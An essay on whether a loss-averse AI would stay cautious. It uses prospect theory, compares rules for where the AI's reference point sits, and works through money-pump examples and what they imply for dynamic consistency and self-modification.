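# Would a loss-averse AI keep its caution? Moving reference points, money pumps and self-modification

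## How a loss-averse agent values outcomes, and how its reference point can move

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Economists and psychologists have mostly studied it in people and with money. For example, many people refuse to bet $100 on a fair coin toss unless they could win about $200. An outcome counts as a gain if it is above a level called the reference point, and as a loss if it is below that level.

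Loss aversion might also restrain an artificial agent. Suppose a developer builds an AI to increase the welfare of some population, measured on a numerical scale. If the AI maximizes expected welfare, it will accept any risk of harm as long as the expected benefit is even slightly greater. It would stake everything people now have on a 51 percent chance of doubling it, and if it won, it would make the same bet the next day. An AI that gives losses extra weight would turn down many such bets. It would still act to achieve gains, but it would require better odds before risking a loss.

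It is harder to say whether a loss-averse AI would stay cautious. It may act for years in a world that its own actions improve or damage. Other parties may trade with it, and it may at some point be able to edit its own preferences. Its caution then depends largely on how its reference point moves, which we can often leave vague when talking about people.

Other researchers have proposed related forms of caution. In *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026), a social planner decides who gets a treatment. Because treatments may harm vulnerable groups, the planner maximizes a risk-adjusted measure of welfare; replacing that measure with the plain expectation makes the planner risk-neutral again. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) presents risk aversion in AI systems as a way to make cooperative arrangements with them feasible, presumably because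 a system that dislikes gambles would prefer a modest sure payment to a bet on seizing everything. The training also increased preferences for myopic (short-sighted) reward, and the paper advises against relying on the training as a safety layer before anyone understands such side effects. Both papers deal with risk aversion in general, whereas loss aversion in its simplest form makes an agent cautious only about gambles whose outcomes fall on both sides of the reference point.

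### Prospect theory's value function

The standard account of loss aversion comes from *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979), which aims to describe how people actually choose between risky options. Economists had assumed that people care about the wealth they end up with. *Prospect Theory* reports a pair of experiments that are evidence against this assumption. In the first, 70 people imagined that they had just received 1,000 on top of whatever they owned, and chose between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000. 84 percent took the certain 500. In the second, 68 other people imagined that they had received 2,000, and chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. This time 69 percent gambled. Yet both problems offer the same final wealth, since people end up either 1,500 richer for certain or with an even chance of being 1,000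 or 2,000 richer.

Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people value changes in wealth or welfare rather than final states. They proposed a value function with its zero at the reference point and a steeper slope for losses than for gains. The curve also flattens in both directions, so each further unit matters less the further it is from the reference point. They later called this property diminishing sensitivity. They expected the same shape to hold for things other than money, such as the number of lives that might be lost or saved because of a policy.

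Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated the value curve from experimental data. They had 25 graduate students make choices at a computer for three hours and fitted a function to each student's choices. At the median, a gain of x was worth x to the power 0.88, and a loss of the same size counted 2.25 times as much. They also asked students for the smallest prize for which they would accept an even chance of winning it or losing $100, and the median answer was $202.

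Later estimates of the loss weight, the factor by which losses count more than gains, are mostly below 2.25. Healthcare Economist's short review, *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024), lists 1.31 from 17 studies of financial lotteries, and 1.49 and 1.73 (from two versions of a model) for 33 studies of consumer choice. A 2024 meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues gave a higher estimate, but still below 2.25. Some critics, including Yechiam, and Gal and Rucker, dispute the evidence for loss aversion more broadly. Collins, also a sceptic of behavioural science, discusses their case in *Kahneman and Tversky’s “debatable” loss aversion assumption* but does not fully accept it. According to *Reference-Dependent Preferences* by O’Donoghue and Sprenger (2018), loss aversion was the part of the theory in which Kahneman and Tversky themselves had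 least confidence.

This dispute has limited bearing on AI design, because prospect theory describes people, while a developer who gives an AI a loss weight is choosing a number, not estimating one. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Prospect Theory*, notes that a theory that better predicts human choices is not necessarily the best one for an artificial agent to follow, and it returns to ordinary utility theory for its own agents. The case for a loss-averse AI therefore has to rest on what the AI would do, not on the fact that people are loss-averse.

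The simplest function with loss aversion drops the flattening and keeps only the change of slope:

v(x) = x if x is zero or more
v(x) = 2.5x if x is less than zero

Here x is the distance from the reference point and 2.5 is the loss weight. Benartzi and Thaler (1993), in *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, used this function as an illustration when explaining why investors demand such high returns on stocks. The function also leaves out prospect theory's distortion of probabilities. People behave as if small probabilities were larger than they are, and a designer has no obvious reason to build that in.

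Leaving out diminishing sensitivity also makes an agent safer. An agent with the median curve of 1992 (and undistorted probabilities) that is 1,000 units below its reference point would accept an even chance of winning back the 1,000 or losing another 1,100, although the bet loses 50 units on average. The curve flattens as losses grow, so losing another 1,100 would hurt less than recovering the 1,000 would help. The loss weight doesn't change the choice, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison. An agent with the two straight lines would refuse the bet. Kahneman and Tversky noticed the same pattern in people: a person who "has not made peace with his losses" accepts gambles that he would otherwise refuse. An AI with the full human curve would therefore be most reckless after things had gone badly, which is close to the opposite of what anyone wants from it.

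### One gamble

Benartzi and Thaler motivated their function with a story about the economist Paul Samuelson, who offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused because, he said, he would feel the loss more than the gain, but he added that he would happily take a hundred such bets. If we replace dollars with units of welfare, the bet becomes a simple model of the choice facing a welfare-maximizing AI, which must decide whether to adopt a policy that is equally likely to raise welfare by 200 units or lower it by 100. From here on, calculations about this gamble are illustrations, not published results, unless a source is given.

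The expected value of the gamble is

0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × (−100) = +50.

An AI that cares only about average welfare accepts. For the loss-averse AI, with its reference point at the present level of welfare, the loss of 100 counts as 250:

0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 2.5 × (−100) = 100 − 125 = −25.

Leaving things as they are is worth zero, so the agent refuses.

O'Donoghue and Sprenger show that an agent of this kind accepts an even-chance bet only when the possible gain exceeds the loss weight times the possible loss. With a weight of 2.5 and a possible loss of 100, the gain has to be more than 250. Any weight under 2 would lead the agent to accept the gamble that this agent refuses, and the three meta-analytic figures for people quoted above are all under 2. A developer who copied the average human from those studies would get an AI that takes the gamble, although it would still decline bets where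 the gain is closer to the loss, such as an even chance of winning 120 or losing 100.

Loss aversion makes an agent cautious about near-even bets. Collins gives the example of a coin toss that wins $550 or loses $500, which someone who counts losses double will turn down although it is favourable. When the possible loss is a catastrophe, the same rule only raises the gain the agent requires before taking the risk. A policy might have a 1 percent chance of destroying 10,000 units of welfare and a 99 percent chance of a gain. An agent that maximizes expected value goes ahead if the gain is more than about 101 units. An agent that weights losses two and a half times as heavily as gains goes ahead if it is more than about 253. No loss weight of ordinary size will make an agent refuse some losses whatever the gain, so anyone who wants that needs a different design.

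### Expected value and expected utility

An expected-value maximizer weights each possible amount of the good, here units of welfare, by its probability and picks the option with the highest average. An expected-utility maximizer first assigns each level of welfare a number, its utility, and then picks the option with the highest average utility.

The distinction goes back to the eighteenth century and the St. Petersburg paradox. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads, then pays Paul 2 ducats if that took one toss, 4 if it took two, 8 if it took three, and so on. The expected payment is infinite, yet nobody thinks Paul would demand an infinite price for his place in the game. Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people maximize expected utility, and that each additional ducat adds less utility than the one before.

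The shape of the utility function determines the agent's attitude to risk. If the function is a straight line, the agent is neutral to risk and makes the same choices as an expected-value maximizer. If each further unit adds less utility than the one before, the agent is risk-averse, meaning that it prefers a certain amount to a gamble with the same average. There is therefore no limit to how cautious an expected-utility maximizer can be. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (Udovichenko, Croissant and colleagues, 2025) trains agents that maximize the expectation of an exponential utility function and sometimes give up some expected return to reduce risk.

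Suppose the developers of a loss-averse agent set its reference point once, at some level of welfare R, and never move it. Every final level of welfare W then has exactly one value, v(W − R), however the agent got there. A function that gives each final level one number is a utility function, so the agent is already an expected-utility maximizer. It is mildly cautious because the function's slope is 2.5 below R and only 1 above it. An argument that rational agents must maximize expected utility is therefore no objection to this agent. An objection to its caution would have to show that rational agents must maximize the expected value of W itself, which is a much stronger conclusion.

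If an agent's reference point follows its present position, the value it places on an outcome depends on where it starts. It values ending with welfare of 1,000 at +100 if welfare now stands at 900, but at −250 if welfare now stands at 1,100. No single function of final welfare can give both values, though one is enough for a loss-averse agent with a fixed reference point. Kahneman and Tversky observed that, strictly speaking, value has two arguments, the starting position and the change from it, and they compared a person's attitude to money to a book with a page for each level of assets.

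### Five rules for the reference point

Prospect theory leaves the choice of reference point largely open. *Prospect Theory* puts it at a person's current assets in most cases, and at an expectation or an aspiration in some. O'Donoghue and Sprenger call this a powerful degree of freedom, since a suitable reference point lets the model fit many behaviours. Psychologists can work with that flexibility, but an AI's developer has to give the machine a definite rule. This section compares five candidates.

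An agent with a *fixed reference* always compares outcomes with the same level, such as the welfare of the world on the day its developers switched it on. Kahneman and Tversky discuss a special case, the person who thinks in terms of total assets, whose reference point is in effect zero wealth. They thought that thinking this way was probably the most effective way to stop people from taking risks to avoid losses. Setting the reference that low would be a mistake for an AI with the two-line function, because if no outcome can fall below the reference, every outcome counts as a gain, the loss weight never applies, and the agent behaves exactly like an expected-value maximizer.

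Under a *current-state reference*, the agent compares the whole future with its situation at the moment of choice, so the reference point moves when that situation changes. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of twins, Andy and Bobbie, who have the same tastes and are indifferent between a job with a $10,000 raise and a job with an extra day of holiday each month. They toss a coin and take one job each. When the company later offers them $500 each to swap, prospect theory predicts that both will refuse, because each now uses their current job as the reference point and gives more weight to what they would lose by swapping than to what they would gain. Before the coin toss, each would have preferred either job with an extra $500 to the other job without it.

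*Running-total scoring* also starts from the present level, but the agent scores each period's gain or loss against the level one period before and maximizes the expected sum of the scores. Suppose that welfare rises by 100 units in one year and falls by 100 in the next. Judged together from the starting point, the two changes cancel out, but the running total is 100 − 250 = −150. Benartzi and Thaler model investors in nearly this way. They separate the planning horizon, which may be thirty years, from the evaluation period, the interval over which the investor adds up returns before feeling them as gains or losses. They find that an evaluation period of about a year would account for the historical gap between stock and bond returns. Running-total scoring and the current-state reference agree on a single gamble. They can differ over a series because, as Benartzi and Thaler point out, two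 of Samuelson's bets are acceptable as a package but unacceptable one at a time.

With an *inaction baseline*, the agent compares the outcome of its action with what would have happened had it done nothing. Penalties meant to keep reinforcement-learning agents from causing side effects also use this comparison. The inaction baseline differs from the current state when the world would change without the agent's action. Suppose that welfare will rise by 300 units whatever the agent does, and that the running gamble would come on top of that. Measured from the inaction baseline, the gamble is still +200 or −100, and the agent refuses. Measured from the present, it leads to +500 or +200, an average of 350 against a certain 300 with no possible loss, so an agent with a current-state reference accepts. That agent also accepts if welfare is about to fall by 300, because the gamble then leads to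 −100 or −400, which counts as −625 on average after weighting, against −750 for doing nothing. So a current-state reference gives steady caution only when things would stay roughly as they are if the agent did nothing.

Finally, the agent may have an *expectation-based reference*, meaning it compares what it gets with what it recently expected to get. Koszegi and Rabin (2004) argue in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* that people do this. An employee who was sure of a 10 percent raise may feel a 5 percent raise as a loss. They think most laboratory evidence that people use the status quo as their reference point fits expectations equally well, because people in those experiments plausibly expect to keep what they have.

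When the expectation is itself uncertain, Koszegi and Rabin have the agent compare each outcome with every outcome it thought possible, and average the results. In the running gamble, the agent then does whatever it expected to do. (The sums here count gains and losses only; Koszegi and Rabin add an ordinary utility of consumption.) If it expected to decline, its reference point is zero and the gamble is worth −25, so it declines. If it expected to accept, declining means comparing zero with either a gain of 200, which counts as −500, or a loss of 100, which counts as +100. The two are equally likely, so declining is worth −200 on average. If it accepts, a quarter of the time it gets 200 where it might have lost 100, a gain of 300, and a quarter of the time the reverse happens, which counts as −750. Otherwise the result matches the comparison and counts as zero. The average is −112.5, which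 is better than −200, so it accepts.

The agent does whatever it expected to do. Koszegi and Rabin find the same pattern in shoppers. At some prices, whether a shopper buys shoes depends on whether she expected to buy them. This is only a curiosity of demand theory for human shoppers, but it looks like a serious defect in a restraint on an AI, because anyone who can influence what the agent expects, including the agent itself, can switch off its caution.

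### What each kind of reference gives up

Comparing the fixed reference with the current-state reference shows the basic trade-off most clearly. Suppose the fixed reference is zero, the current level of welfare is w, and the agent faces the same gamble as before.

If w lies between 0 and 100, winning leads to w + 200, a gain, and losing leads to w − 100, a loss. The gamble is worth

0.5 × (w + 200) + 0.5 × 2.5 × (w − 100) = 1.75w − 25,

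and standing pat is worth w. The gamble is better when 0.75w is more than 25, that is, when w is more than 33 1/3. If w lies between −200 and 0, the gamble is again worth 1.75w − 25, but standing pat is now worth 2.5w, since the agent is already in the region of losses. The gamble is better when w is less than −33 1/3. Further out in either direction, no outcome of the gamble crosses the reference point. The agent is then neutral to risk, as O’Donoghue and Sprenger note for any case in which all outcomes lie on one side, and it takes the bet for its positive average.

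So the agent refuses only while it is within 33 1/3 units of the reference point on either side, and it is indifferent at the two limits. If the reference point is instead the agent's current state, and nothing would change if it refused, then refusing is always worth zero and accepting is always worth −25, so the agent always refuses.

| Welfare now | Standing pat, fixed reference | Gamble, fixed reference | Choice with fixed reference | Choice with current-state reference |
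|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | −2,500 | −2,375 | accepts | refuses |
| −50 | −125 | −112.5 | accepts | refuses |
| −20 | −50 | −60 | refuses | refuses |
| 0 | 0 | −25 | refuses | refuses |
| +20 | +20 | +10 | refuses | refuses |
| +50 | +50 | +62.5 | accepts | refuses |
| +1,000 | +1,000 | +1,050 | accepts | refuses |

If the reference point is fixed, then the better the AI does its job, the further the world rises above that point, and the more freely the AI gambles with what it has achieved. This is a drawback of a fixed reference point, even though it fits neatly into expected-utility theory. People sometimes behave in a similar way. Benartzi and Thaler mention the "house money" effect, in which people who have just won money show less loss aversion towards bets that do not risk all of their recent winnings.

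With a fixed reference, the agent still refuses some large risks. The band around the reference in which it refuses a bet widens with the stakes. For an even chance of winning twice what it may lose, the band extends a third of the possible loss to either side. At +1,000 the agent therefore refuses such a bet only if the possible loss is more than 3,000. It accepts a possible loss of 2,000, although losing would leave the world 1,000 units below where it was when the AI began. A fixed reference perhaps mainly guards against disasters big enough to undo all the progress since the start and a good deal more, and the loss needed to make the agent refuse grows with every improvement.

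An expected-utility maximizer with an exponential utility function can refuse the running gamble at every level without a moving reference point, because its attitude to a given gamble does not depend on its current level. But to refuse that gamble, its utility function must curve so sharply that it also refuses every even-chance bet with a possible loss of about 144 units or more, however large the possible gain. O'Donoghue and Sprenger cite a theorem by Rabin that shows the problem is general. A cautious expected-utility maximizer that refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at all levels of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. A loss-averse agent whose reference point is its current state avoids this problem. It refuses the running gamble at every level but still accepts an even chance of gaining 2,600 or losing 1,000. Letting the reference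 point move is attractive mainly because the agent's caution then stays in proportion to the stakes and does not fade as the world improves.

The table already shows one drawback of using the current state as the reference point. After a fall to −1,000, the agent treats the new level as normal and gives no extra weight to repairing the damage, whereas an agent with a fixed reference counts each recovered unit at 2.5. A more troubling problem is that the agent's choices can reverse over time. Suppose welfare is at zero and the agent is asked whether it would take the gamble later, if welfare has risen to 1,000 by then. Measured from zero, both outcomes of the gamble are large gains, and they average 1,050, compared with 1,000 for declining, so the agent says yes. When the time comes, it measures from 1,000 and says no.

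Philosophers and economists have several tests for this kind of disagreement within one agent. A money pump is a series of trades that the agent is willing to make one by one but that leaves it worse off than when it began. Any trader who finds such a series can exploit the agent. An agent is dynamically consistent if its later choices carry out the plan that it now judges best. An agent that can change its own preferences is reflectively stable if it would choose to keep them. A moving reference point raises concerns on all three counts, while a fixed one raises few.

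Kahneman and Tversky wrote that their departures from expected utility, such as attaching value to changes, must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences" like inconsistent and circular preferences. They did not regard this as an objection, since they were describing people. They thought that a person who notices such an anomaly will normally correct it, and that the anomalies persist because people often have no opportunity to notice them. An AI that can inspect its own preferences, and perhaps rewrite them, may have that opportunity whenever it chooses.

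## Checking whether the agent can be traded into a loss

The standard money pump works on an agent whose preferences form a cycle. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and holds C. A trader offers it B in return for C and a small fee, and the agent accepts because it prefers B. The trader then offers A for B and a fee, then C for A and a fee, and the agent accepts both. It now holds C again but has paid three fees, and the trader can repeat the trades.

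An agent with a fixed reference point cannot be traded into a loss this way, because it gives each outcome one number, and three numbers cannot form a cycle in which each is higher than the next. An agent that uses its current state as the reference point is harder to judge, because each trade may change how it ranks the options in the next.

A ranking that changes need not be circular, though. Munro and Sugden (2001), in *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*, describe an experiment by Jack Knetsch, who gave some people a coffee mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered each of them a swap a few minutes later. People tended to keep what they had. A two-step money pump would need the opposite pattern, with mug owners wanting chocolate and chocolate owners wanting mugs. Munro and Sugden suggest that the same reluctance makes longer cycles of trades harder to set up, since each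 trade requires the agent to give up what it has.

### Why straight-line values block the pump

For the two-line value function there is a short proof. Suppose the agent holds amounts of several goods, each measured in units of welfare. (For a welfare-maximizing AI, the goods might be the welfare of different districts.) Its reference point is whatever it holds now. It judges each offer by itself, and if it refuses, its holdings stay as they are. Write G for everything it gains in a trade, L for everything it gives up, including any fee, and λ for the loss weight. The agent accepts only if

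G − λL ≥ 0.

The trade changes the plain, unweighted total of its goods by G − L. Since G is at least λL,

G − L ≥ (λ − 1)L ≥ 0 whenever λ is 1 or more.

No accepted trade lowers the unweighted total. With a loss weight of 2.5, each accepted trade raises it by at least 1.5 times whatever the agent gives up. A money pump would have to leave the agent with what it started with minus something, which is a lower total, so no series of accepted trades can form one. The reference point moves after every trade, but this doesn't change the result because the unweighted total doesn't depend on it.

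The same proof covers gambles if G and L stand for the average gain and the average loss. The agent may still lose through bad luck, but no finite series of gambles that it accepts one by one can leave it worse off on average, so none can guarantee a loss.

The proof assumes that the agent can refuse at no cost. If a trader can force the running gamble on it, the agent will pay up to 10 units to avoid the gamble, because it values both the gamble and a payment of 10 at −25. It will pay again the next day. This weakness to threats comes with caution in general rather than with a moving reference point, since any agent that strictly prefers to refuse a gamble, including a cautious expected-utility maximizer, will pay something to avoid it.

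### Good trades that the agent refuses

A trader can't take anything from the loss-averse agent, but the agent is also hard to help because it refuses some good trades. Suppose a trader offers it 200 units of B for 100 units of A, and then 200 units of A for 100 units of B. Together, the two trades would leave it with 100 more units of each. But the agent counts the 100 units it gives up in each trade as a loss of 250, so each trade is worth 200 − 250 = −50 to it. If it judges offers one at a time, it refuses both.

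A loss-averse agent can be reluctant to swap one thing for an equivalent one. *Third-generation prospect theory*, by Schmidt, Starmer and Sugden, considers a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets and one prize of £100. It compares gains and losses separately for each number that might come up, so exchanging ticket 1 for ticket 2 brings a 1 percent chance of being £100 better off and a 1 percent chance of being £100 worse off. An agent that values gains and losses in proportion to their size, but weights losses 2.5 times as heavily, would want about £1.48 to make the exchange, although either ticket is worth only £1 on average. The paper also cites an experiment by Bar-Hillel and Neter in which people typically refused to exchange their numbered tickets for equivalent ones, even for a small payment.

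The trades the agent does accept can also be troubling. Munro and Sugden point out that if value depends only on changes from current holdings, an agent that accepts a trade will accept it again once its reference point has adjusted, and will continue until it runs out of the good it is giving up. Suppose the goods are the welfare of districts, and such an AI can produce three units in one district for every unit it takes from another. It will keep trading until the second district has none left. The unweighted total rises with every trade, so this is not a money pump, but it would disappoint a developer who hoped loss aversion would protect each district.

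### How diminishing sensitivity lets the pump in

The proof fails if the value curve flattens. In an invented example, an agent counts a gain of x as √x and a loss of x as 2.5 × √x. It holds 100 units of each of 11 goods. A trader asks for 100 units of the first good and offers 9 units of each of the other ten. The ten gains count as 10 × √9 = 30, and the loss counts as 2.5 × √100 = 25, so the agent accepts. The trader then makes the same offer for each of the other goods in turn.

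After 11 trades, the agent has given up 100 units of each good once and received 9 units of it ten times, so it now holds 90 of each. Each trade took 100 units and returned 90, but the agent saw it as an improvement worth 5. If the trader scales the offers down in proportion to the holdings, the agent accepts another round, and after seven rounds it has less than half of what it began with. An agent with straight-line values would have refused the first offer, because it would have counted the gains as 90 and the loss as 250.

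The trader exploits the flattening curve, which gives more weight to many small changes than to one large change of the same total size. A gain of 90 units would count as about 9.5 in one lump, but the trader splits it into ten equal parts that together count as 30, while keeping the loss in one lump.

A trader can still trade an agent with a larger loss weight into a loss, but he needs more goods to do it. Suppose the agent gives up x units of one good and gets back a share s of that amount, with s just below 1, spread evenly over n other goods. The agent values the gains at √(nsx) and the loss at λ√x, where λ is the loss weight, so it accepts when ns is more than λ². The trader needs seven other goods at a weight of 2.5 and 101 at a weight of 10.

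The square root is a strongly bent curve. Its power of 0.5 is at the bottom of the range from 0.5 to 1 that Schmidt and colleagues take as typical of experimental estimates. With the median power and loss weight that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 (0.88 and 2.25), the same pump needs more than 860 other goods. That would be a comfortable margin for a shopper, but not for an AI that scored the welfare of each person in a country as a separate gain or loss.

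If the AI instead scores a single total for everyone, there are no separate goods to rotate, but a gamble with the same numbers can still make it lose. The square-root agent will accept a 10 in 11 chance of gaining 9 units and a 1 in 11 chance of losing 100, because it values the bet at (30 − 25)/11, which is positive. The bet loses 10/11 of a unit on average, so an agent that keeps accepting it will lose an average of 1,000 units over 1,100 bets. An agent with the 1992 curve (and undistorted probabilities) can make the same mistake, but only when the chance of the loss is below about 1 in 860. Rare catastrophes have odds like these, and they are the kind of risk that loss aversion was supposed to discourage.

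### Longer and shorter circles

A pump on this kind of agent usually needs at least three trades. Schmidt and colleagues prove that an agent will never accept a swap and then want to reverse it if its loss weight, λ, is above 1 and its curve bends in the same way for gains and losses. Their proof deals with gains and losses in different states of the world, but the algebra carries over to goods. Let P be the value of what the agent gains by swapping and Q the value of what it loses, both before applying the loss weight. The swap is worth P − λQ, and swapping back is worth Q − λP. These add up to (1 − λ)(P + Q), which is negative because λ is above 1, so the two swaps can't both be attractive.

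The condition about equal bending is needed, as Koszegi and Rabin show with an example in which the curve flattens for gains but is straight for losses. One lottery pays 0, 10 or 20 with equal chances, and another pays 0 or 20 with equal chances plus a small guaranteed amount of a second good. Whichever lottery the agent has as its reference point, it prefers the other. Koszegi and Rabin acknowledge that their theory breaks the "no-cycling" rule that some theorists propose, but say they do not find the rule compelling even as a norm. They were describing people, though, and a developer whose AI will meet traders has a more practical reason to want the rule to hold.

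Three trades can be enough for a money pump, even with only two goods. Munro and Sugden construct an agent that starts with 1 unit of the first good and 3 of the second. It twice gives up a unit of the second good for a unit of the first, each time counting the gain as 12 and the loss as 10, which leaves it with 3 and 1. It then gives up two units of the first good for two of the second, counting the gain as 17 and the loss as 14. It is now back where it started, although it strictly preferred to make each trade and would have paid a little to do so. The agent counts losing two units of the first good at once as a loss of 14, hardly more than the 13 for losing one, whereas it counted gaining them one at a time as 12 each.

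Munro and Sugden built this example to test the theory of Tversky and Kahneman (1991), which extended loss aversion from gambles to choices among bundles of goods. The theory assumes loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity for both gains and losses. The example satisfies all three assumptions, so the theory allows circles. But the theory takes the reference point as given, so no trade within it moves that point. The circle becomes a money pump only if we also assume that the reference point follows the agent's holdings. Munro and Sugden think people's reference points do follow quickly, and that such preferences would set off "an endless pass-the-parcel circulation of goods". They know of no evidence that this happens, and they attribute the prediction to the assumption of diminishing sensitivity for losses, which they say explains none of the observed behaviour of consumers.

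Their own theory excludes circles by assuming what they call weak acyclicity, which means that if a series of willing exchanges can take the agent from x to y, the agent does not strictly prefer x once it has y. They write that money-pump arguments therefore have no force against their theory, which is true, but only because of this assumption. They defend the assumption by suggesting that people who trade in markets would learn not to have exploitable preferences, and that attachment to the status quo works against circles. Neither point helps a developer much, because a developer has to find a value function that makes the assumption true.

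Munro and Sugden do supply one family of such functions. If x is a bundle of goods and r is the reference bundle, the agent chooses by

u(x, r) = A(r) × [Σ γᵢ rᵢ^(ρ−β) xᵢ^β]^(1/β),

where the γᵢ are weights on the goods, A(r) is a scaling factor that doesn't affect choices from a given reference point, and β is no larger than ρ, which is below 1. Behind this function is an ordinary one that doesn't mention the reference point:

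ν(x) = [Σ γᵢ xᵢ^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Munro and Sugden call ν the long-run utility. No exchange that the agent accepts lowers ν, but when β is less than ρ, the reference point makes the agent turn down some exchanges that would raise it. In the proof for straight-line values, accepted exchanges likewise never lower the unweighted total.

This suggests a practical test. If a developer can find a fixed measure that no accepted trade lowers, and that falls whenever the agent has less of everything, the agent can't be pumped one trade at a time. (Whether an agent that avoids every kind of pump must maximize expected utility is a separate and disputed question.) The family above passes this test, but its curves have no kink at the reference point. For very small exchanges, the agent therefore behaves almost exactly like an ordinary maximizer of ν, and it is noticeably reluctant only when the exchange is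 large.

### How far ahead the agent looks

The agent with 11 goods looks only one trade ahead. If it had compared the end of the round with the beginning, it would have seen a loss of 10 units in each of the 11 goods, which it values at −11 × 2.5 × √10, or about −87. A current-state agent that knew which offers were coming and how it would answer each one would not have completed the round of trades.

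This holds for any finite series of offers and any value curve. At the last offer, the agent accepts only if it ranks the result at least as high as what it then holds. At the offer before that, it could refuse and reach the last offer with the same holdings, so refusing leads to a result that it ranks, from its current position, no lower than those holdings. It accepts only if accepting leads to a result that it ranks at least as high as the one it would get by refusing. The same reasoning applies to each earlier offer, so the agent never ends with a result, such as 90 of everything instead of 100, that it would initially have ranked below its starting position.

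But the agent has to foresee changes in its own reference point as well as the offers. Otherwise looking ahead makes matters worse, even with straight-line values. Suppose a trader offers 50 units of B for 60 units of A today, and promises to return the 60 units of A tomorrow for 30 units of B. Judged from today's holdings, the two trades together gain 20 units of B and lose no A, so the agent makes today's trade. By tomorrow its reference point has moved. Getting back the 60 units of A now counts as 60, and giving up 30 units of B counts as −75, so it refuses. The trader then makes the same pair of offers with A and B exchanged, and the agent again accepts the first trade and refuses the second. It ends up with 10 fewer units of each good.

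An agent that judged each trade separately would have turned down the first offer. The proof for straight-line values therefore rules out pumping a short-sighted agent, and reasoning backwards from the last offer rules out pumping a fully far-sighted one, but an agent in between can be pumped. People may well be in between. Munro and Sugden assume that traders ignore how their trades will shift their reference points, and they cite findings by Loewenstein and Adler that people fail to predict such shifts.

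Looking ahead has quite different effects under running-total scoring, where the agent scores each trade at the moment it happens and adds up the scores. This agent would score today's trade at −100 and tomorrow's at −15, and refuse both. With straight-line values, it is safe however far it looks ahead. It can always refuse everything and score zero, so any plan it chooses has total gains at least 2.5 times its total losses. With the square-root curve, looking further ahead doesn't make it safe. It sees all 11 trades coming, scores each at +5, and accepts them all for a total of +55, even though it knows it will finish with 90 of everything.

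Foresight also fails if the trader keeps later offers secret. An agent that assumes each of the 11 offers is the last will accept them all. It could learn from the pattern and grow suspicious, but then its protection would come from suspicion rather than from its values. A developer can avoid relying on the agent's guesses about traders by dropping diminishing sensitivity and having the agent judge each trade in isolation or by running-total scoring.

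### When the reference point is an expectation

An expectation-based reference can move without any trade, so a trader can change it just by talking.

Koszegi and Rabin's full model adds the ordinary value of what the agent gets to its score for gains and losses. In this example, that score has a weight of 1, the loss weight is still 2.5, and an object is worth 10 to the agent. If the agent expected to buy the object at price p, buying brings no surprise and is worth 10 − p. Not buying is worth p − 25, because the agent gains the p it saves but counts the missing object as a loss of 25. The agent therefore buys if p is 17.5 or less. If it expected not to buy, buying is worth 10 − p in ordinary value, plus 10 for the unexpected object, minus 2.5p for the unexpected expense. The total is 20 − 3.5p, and not buying is worth zero, so the agent buys only if p is about 5.7 or less.

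The same calculation applies to selling. An agent that owns the object and expects to sell it will take any price above about 5.7, because keeping the object would mean losing money it expected to receive. A trader who can set the agent's expectations can therefore pump it in two steps, by selling it the object for 17 and buying it back for 6. The proof against quick reversals doesn't rule this out, because it assumes the reference point is what the agent holds.

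As with the shopper and her shoes, either expectation is self-fulfilling at prices between 5.7 and 17.5. In *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin assume that a person chooses the best of the plans she knows she will carry out, which they call the preferred personal equilibrium. At price p, a plan to buy is worth 10 − p and a plan not to buy is worth zero, so the agent buys only if the price is 10 or less. By the same rule, it sells only for 10 or more, which stops the pump.

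This works when the agent knows the price and chooses its own expectations, but it doesn't stop a seller who lies. If he promises a price of 5, the only self-fulfilling plan is to buy. If he then asks for 12, buying is worth 10 − 12 − 2.5 × 7 = −19.5 and walking away is worth 5 − 25 = −20, so the agent pays 12 for something worth 10. Koszegi and Rabin discuss car dealers who use this tactic, and warn that it can backfire because the higher price feels like a loss. In this example, the tactic would fail at any price above about 12.1.

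An honest seller can also harm the agent by making the price random. Suppose he draws the price uniformly from between 5.7 and 12. At 5.7 the agent buys regardless of what it expected. Because it knows it may buy, going without the object counts partly as a loss, so it will pay a little more. That makes buying more likely and going without worse. Koszegi and Rabin call this the attachment effect, and by their formula the only self-fulfilling plan here is to buy at every price up to 12. The average price is 8.85, which leaves the agent 1.15 in ordinary value. But the agent also compares each price with the others it might have paid, which lowers its utility by about 1.58 on average. By its own measure, it would be better off if the seller had never appeared, even though it is following the best plan available to it.

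Masatlioglu and Raymond (2014) add in *A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence* that choosing the best self-fulfilling plan can lead to intransitive choices, the circular pattern that a money pump exploits.

Kőszegi and Rabin's 2007 paper also has a version of their model for decisions made long before the outcome, as with most insurance. By the time the result arrives, the agent has got used to its decision, so it compares each possible outcome of the option it chose with that option's other possible outcomes. Kőszegi and Rabin call this a choice-acclimating personal equilibrium. Masatlioglu and Raymond note that such choices are always transitive, but the agent may turn down something offered for free.

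Suppose someone offers the agent a free 25 percent chance of gaining 100 units. The ordinary value is 25. With a chance of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, the agent gets 100 where it might have got nothing, which adds 18.75. With the same chance it gets nothing where it might have got 100, which subtracts 46.875. The sum is −3.125, so the agent refuses, although the offer can't leave it with less than it has. In general, Kőszegi and Rabin's formula for the value of a chance p of a gain g is

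pg × [1 − (1 − p)η(λ − 1)],

where η is the weight on the gain-loss score. With η at 1 and λ at 2.5, this is negative whenever p is below one third, however large the gain. If the agent already had such a chance, it would pay 3 units to have it taken away, which no expected-utility maximizer that prefers more welfare to less would do.

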